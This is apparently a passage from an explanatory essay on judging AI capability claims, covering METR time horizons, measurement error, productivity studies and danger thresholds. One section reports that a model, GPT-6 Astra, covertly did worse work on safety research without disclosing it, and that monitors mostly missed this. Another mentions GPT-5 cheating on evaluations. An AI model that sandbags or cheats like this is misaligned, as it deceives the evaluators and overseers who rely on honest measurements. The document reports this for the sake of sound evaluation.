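Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks models could complete 80% of the time were about five times shorter than those they could complete 50% of the time, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 27-hour horizon has an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours.

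The figure also depends on whose time METR measures. On a small set of METR's own programming problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If the same ratio held for the longer tasks, 27 hours of a contractor's work would take a maintainer 1.5 to 5.4 hours. An employer who wants to replace an experienced employee should therefore expect less than the headline figure.

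The same proportional increase in the length of tasks AI can complete can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

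The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single time horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler varied how the analysis treats human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in those completion times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, an estimate of 27 hours could mean a true horizon as low as about 12 hours or as high as about 62.

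A larger uncertainty is how far the time horizon applies to other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that faster progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models on the result. Some of METR's newer tasks need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do report improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so models lag on this kind of work but are still getting better at it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the habit of treating the graph as a countdown to the replacement of office workers, which assumes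 that this lag will not matter.

### From finished tasks to finished work

OpenAI has measured its agents on tasks its own researchers give them, which removes some of the doubt about whether a benchmark resembles real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but Udinmwen (2026) points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the code that runs a finished model. A manager who relied on the average would check the monitoring more than necessary and the inference code too little.

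Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement if they assign harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, but overstates it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents fail. OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), describes the tasks as increasingly complex, which favours the first possibility. It also warns that research as a whole will probably not speed up as much as measures of coding and experiments suggest.

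A study of software developers supports that warning. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found increases of up to 180% in coding activity but only 30% in software releases. Downloads did not rise to match. One possible reason is that writing code is only part of producing a release. Suppose it takes 36% of the time, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same. The time per release falls to

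0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, so output rises by about 30%. The 36% is an invented figure, chosen to fit, but it shows that the two findings are compatible. Even an infinitely fast programmer would raise output by only 56% in this example until somebody sped up the design, testing and review.

METR has tried to measure AI's effect on research directly at Anthropic. According to Newsroom America, its study suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress there. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers cannot judge that evidence for themselves, but they are in a slightly better position than with Google's secret chip designs because an outsider has at least seen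 it.

### When a score is too low

Evaluations can also understate what AI can do, and sceptics seldom look for this as carefully as they look for leaked answers. SWE-bench Verified's strict tests are one example, and the human times behind METR's horizons may be another. The original analysis ignored people's failed attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

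Poor prompts and tools have a similar effect. A model on its own cannot run code or open a file, so evaluators give it software, called a scaffold, that lets it do so. Epoch AI notes that it significantly upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so a rise in its reported scores around that date could come from better tools rather than better models. The required answer format also matters, as it did in the test of ChatGPT Health.

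Old models are a more common cause, especially in medicine, where trials are slow. The models that Bean and colleagues gave to the British public dated from 2024. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how quickly such results can go out of date. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. The second estimate was very uncertain (confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had too few long tasks left that the model could not do.

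A model may also hold back effort. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. An evaluator who used only the safety version would have underestimated what the model could do by more than a third. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts but did not find the exact cause, and its monitoring programs mostly missed the behaviour.

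Evaluators can catch this by comparing matched tasks or by reading the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating, which would inflate a score. An evaluator who checks for only one of these faults will get a biased result.

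### Relying on a system and judging its danger

Someone who wants to rely on a system needs it to fail rarely, while someone assessing whether it is dangerous may need to know only whether it can succeed once. The table uses the curve from METR's method to show how far apart these standards are for a model with a 27-hour horizon, assuming that the β of 2025 still holds.

| Length of task for a person | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 20 attempts |
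|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 99% | Almost certain |
| 5.4 hours | 80% | Almost certain |
| 27 hours | 50% | Almost certain |
| 200 hours | 15% | 96% |

A 15% success rate can be far too low for a customer but still far too high for someone responsible for preventing harm. A business that can tolerate one failure in a hundred could trust this model only with tasks of about eight minutes. A criminal who can make 20 attempts, each with a 15% chance of success, would have about a 96% chance of completing a task that takes a specialist five weeks. Both task lengths are little better than guesses, because the curve is least reliable far from 50%. The 96% would be lower if repeated attempts fail for the same reason, as they may, and in many crimes the first failed attempt alerts the victim.

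Mathematicians can also benefit from a model that usually fails. GPT-6 Astra's 14% on unresolved problems would be a terrible record for an accountant, but a proof checker can separate the successes from the failures with little effort.

Evidence that a model is safe is harder to get than evidence that it is dangerous, because one success settles the second question and no number of failures quite settles the first. If a model fails all 50 attempts at a dangerous task, its true success rate could still be about 6%, since

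0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

An attacker with 50 attempts at that rate would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. The failures are also weak evidence that the model lacks the capability if the evaluator used a weak scaffold or the model deliberately underperformed.

When a test rejects correct code, a customer may pass over a useful tool, and a safety team may underestimate a model's abilities. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company used software tasks as a key part of judging whether a model had reached its "Medium" level of risk from acting autonomously.

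Tests hard enough to establish an upper limit on AI capabilities are also getting expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 specialist hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The companies whose models need testing can afford this much more easily than a university can.

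### The cost of caution

Some people who follow AI closely think that this kind of caution does more harm than the overclaims it guards against. A reader who discounts every announcement until the evidence is complete will be late to recognise the many real advances. Anyone who still cites Läubli and colleagues to show that people translate better than machines is making this mistake. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues used a simple extrapolation to estimate that AI would reach a one-month time horizon, or 167 working hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, public models would reach it around September 2027.

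Cotra, who now works at METR, had a similar experience. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours was close to her original guess, although METR measured it on different tasks. Her January forecast was cautious, but it gave a number and a date, which kept it from becoming a general suspicion of AI.

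The objection is strongest when a model might cause great harm, because the harm may happen before anyone has proof that the model can cause it. A careful reader should then act on weaker evidence. When a claim can be checked quickly, as with the Riemann proof and GraphCast, questioning it causes little delay, so the objection carries the least weight.

### Questions to ask about a new announcement

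1. Who held the answers? CASP's organisers kept the protein structures from DeepMind, whereas the solutions to SWE-bench Verified were on the internet.
2. Who was in the comparison, and what could they use? GPT-4's percentile fell when Martínez compared it with first-time candidates, and Microsoft's doctors had to diagnose rare diseases without reference books.
3. How much of the work did the judges see at once? Microsoft's translations seemed equal to a professional's until raters read whole articles.
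4. How often does the system fail, and what does a failure cost? Only about one in eight of the original Epic sepsis model's alerts was correct in the Michigan test.
5. What happens when someone tries to make it fail? AlphaGo's successors beat the best professionals, but amateurs could learn to beat them with the cyclic attack.
6. Which parts of the job did the test leave out? Radiologists spend about two thirds of their time on something other than diagnosis.
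7. Did anyone measure the promised result? Developers who used AI wrote far more code but released only somewhat more software.
8. Could the score be too low? Cheng and colleagues first tested AlphaChip without the pre-training it needed, and GPT-6 Astra did less than it could on safety research.
9. Which version did the test use, and when? GPT-5's record on the Erdős problems in October 2025 was a poor guide to the models of 2026.
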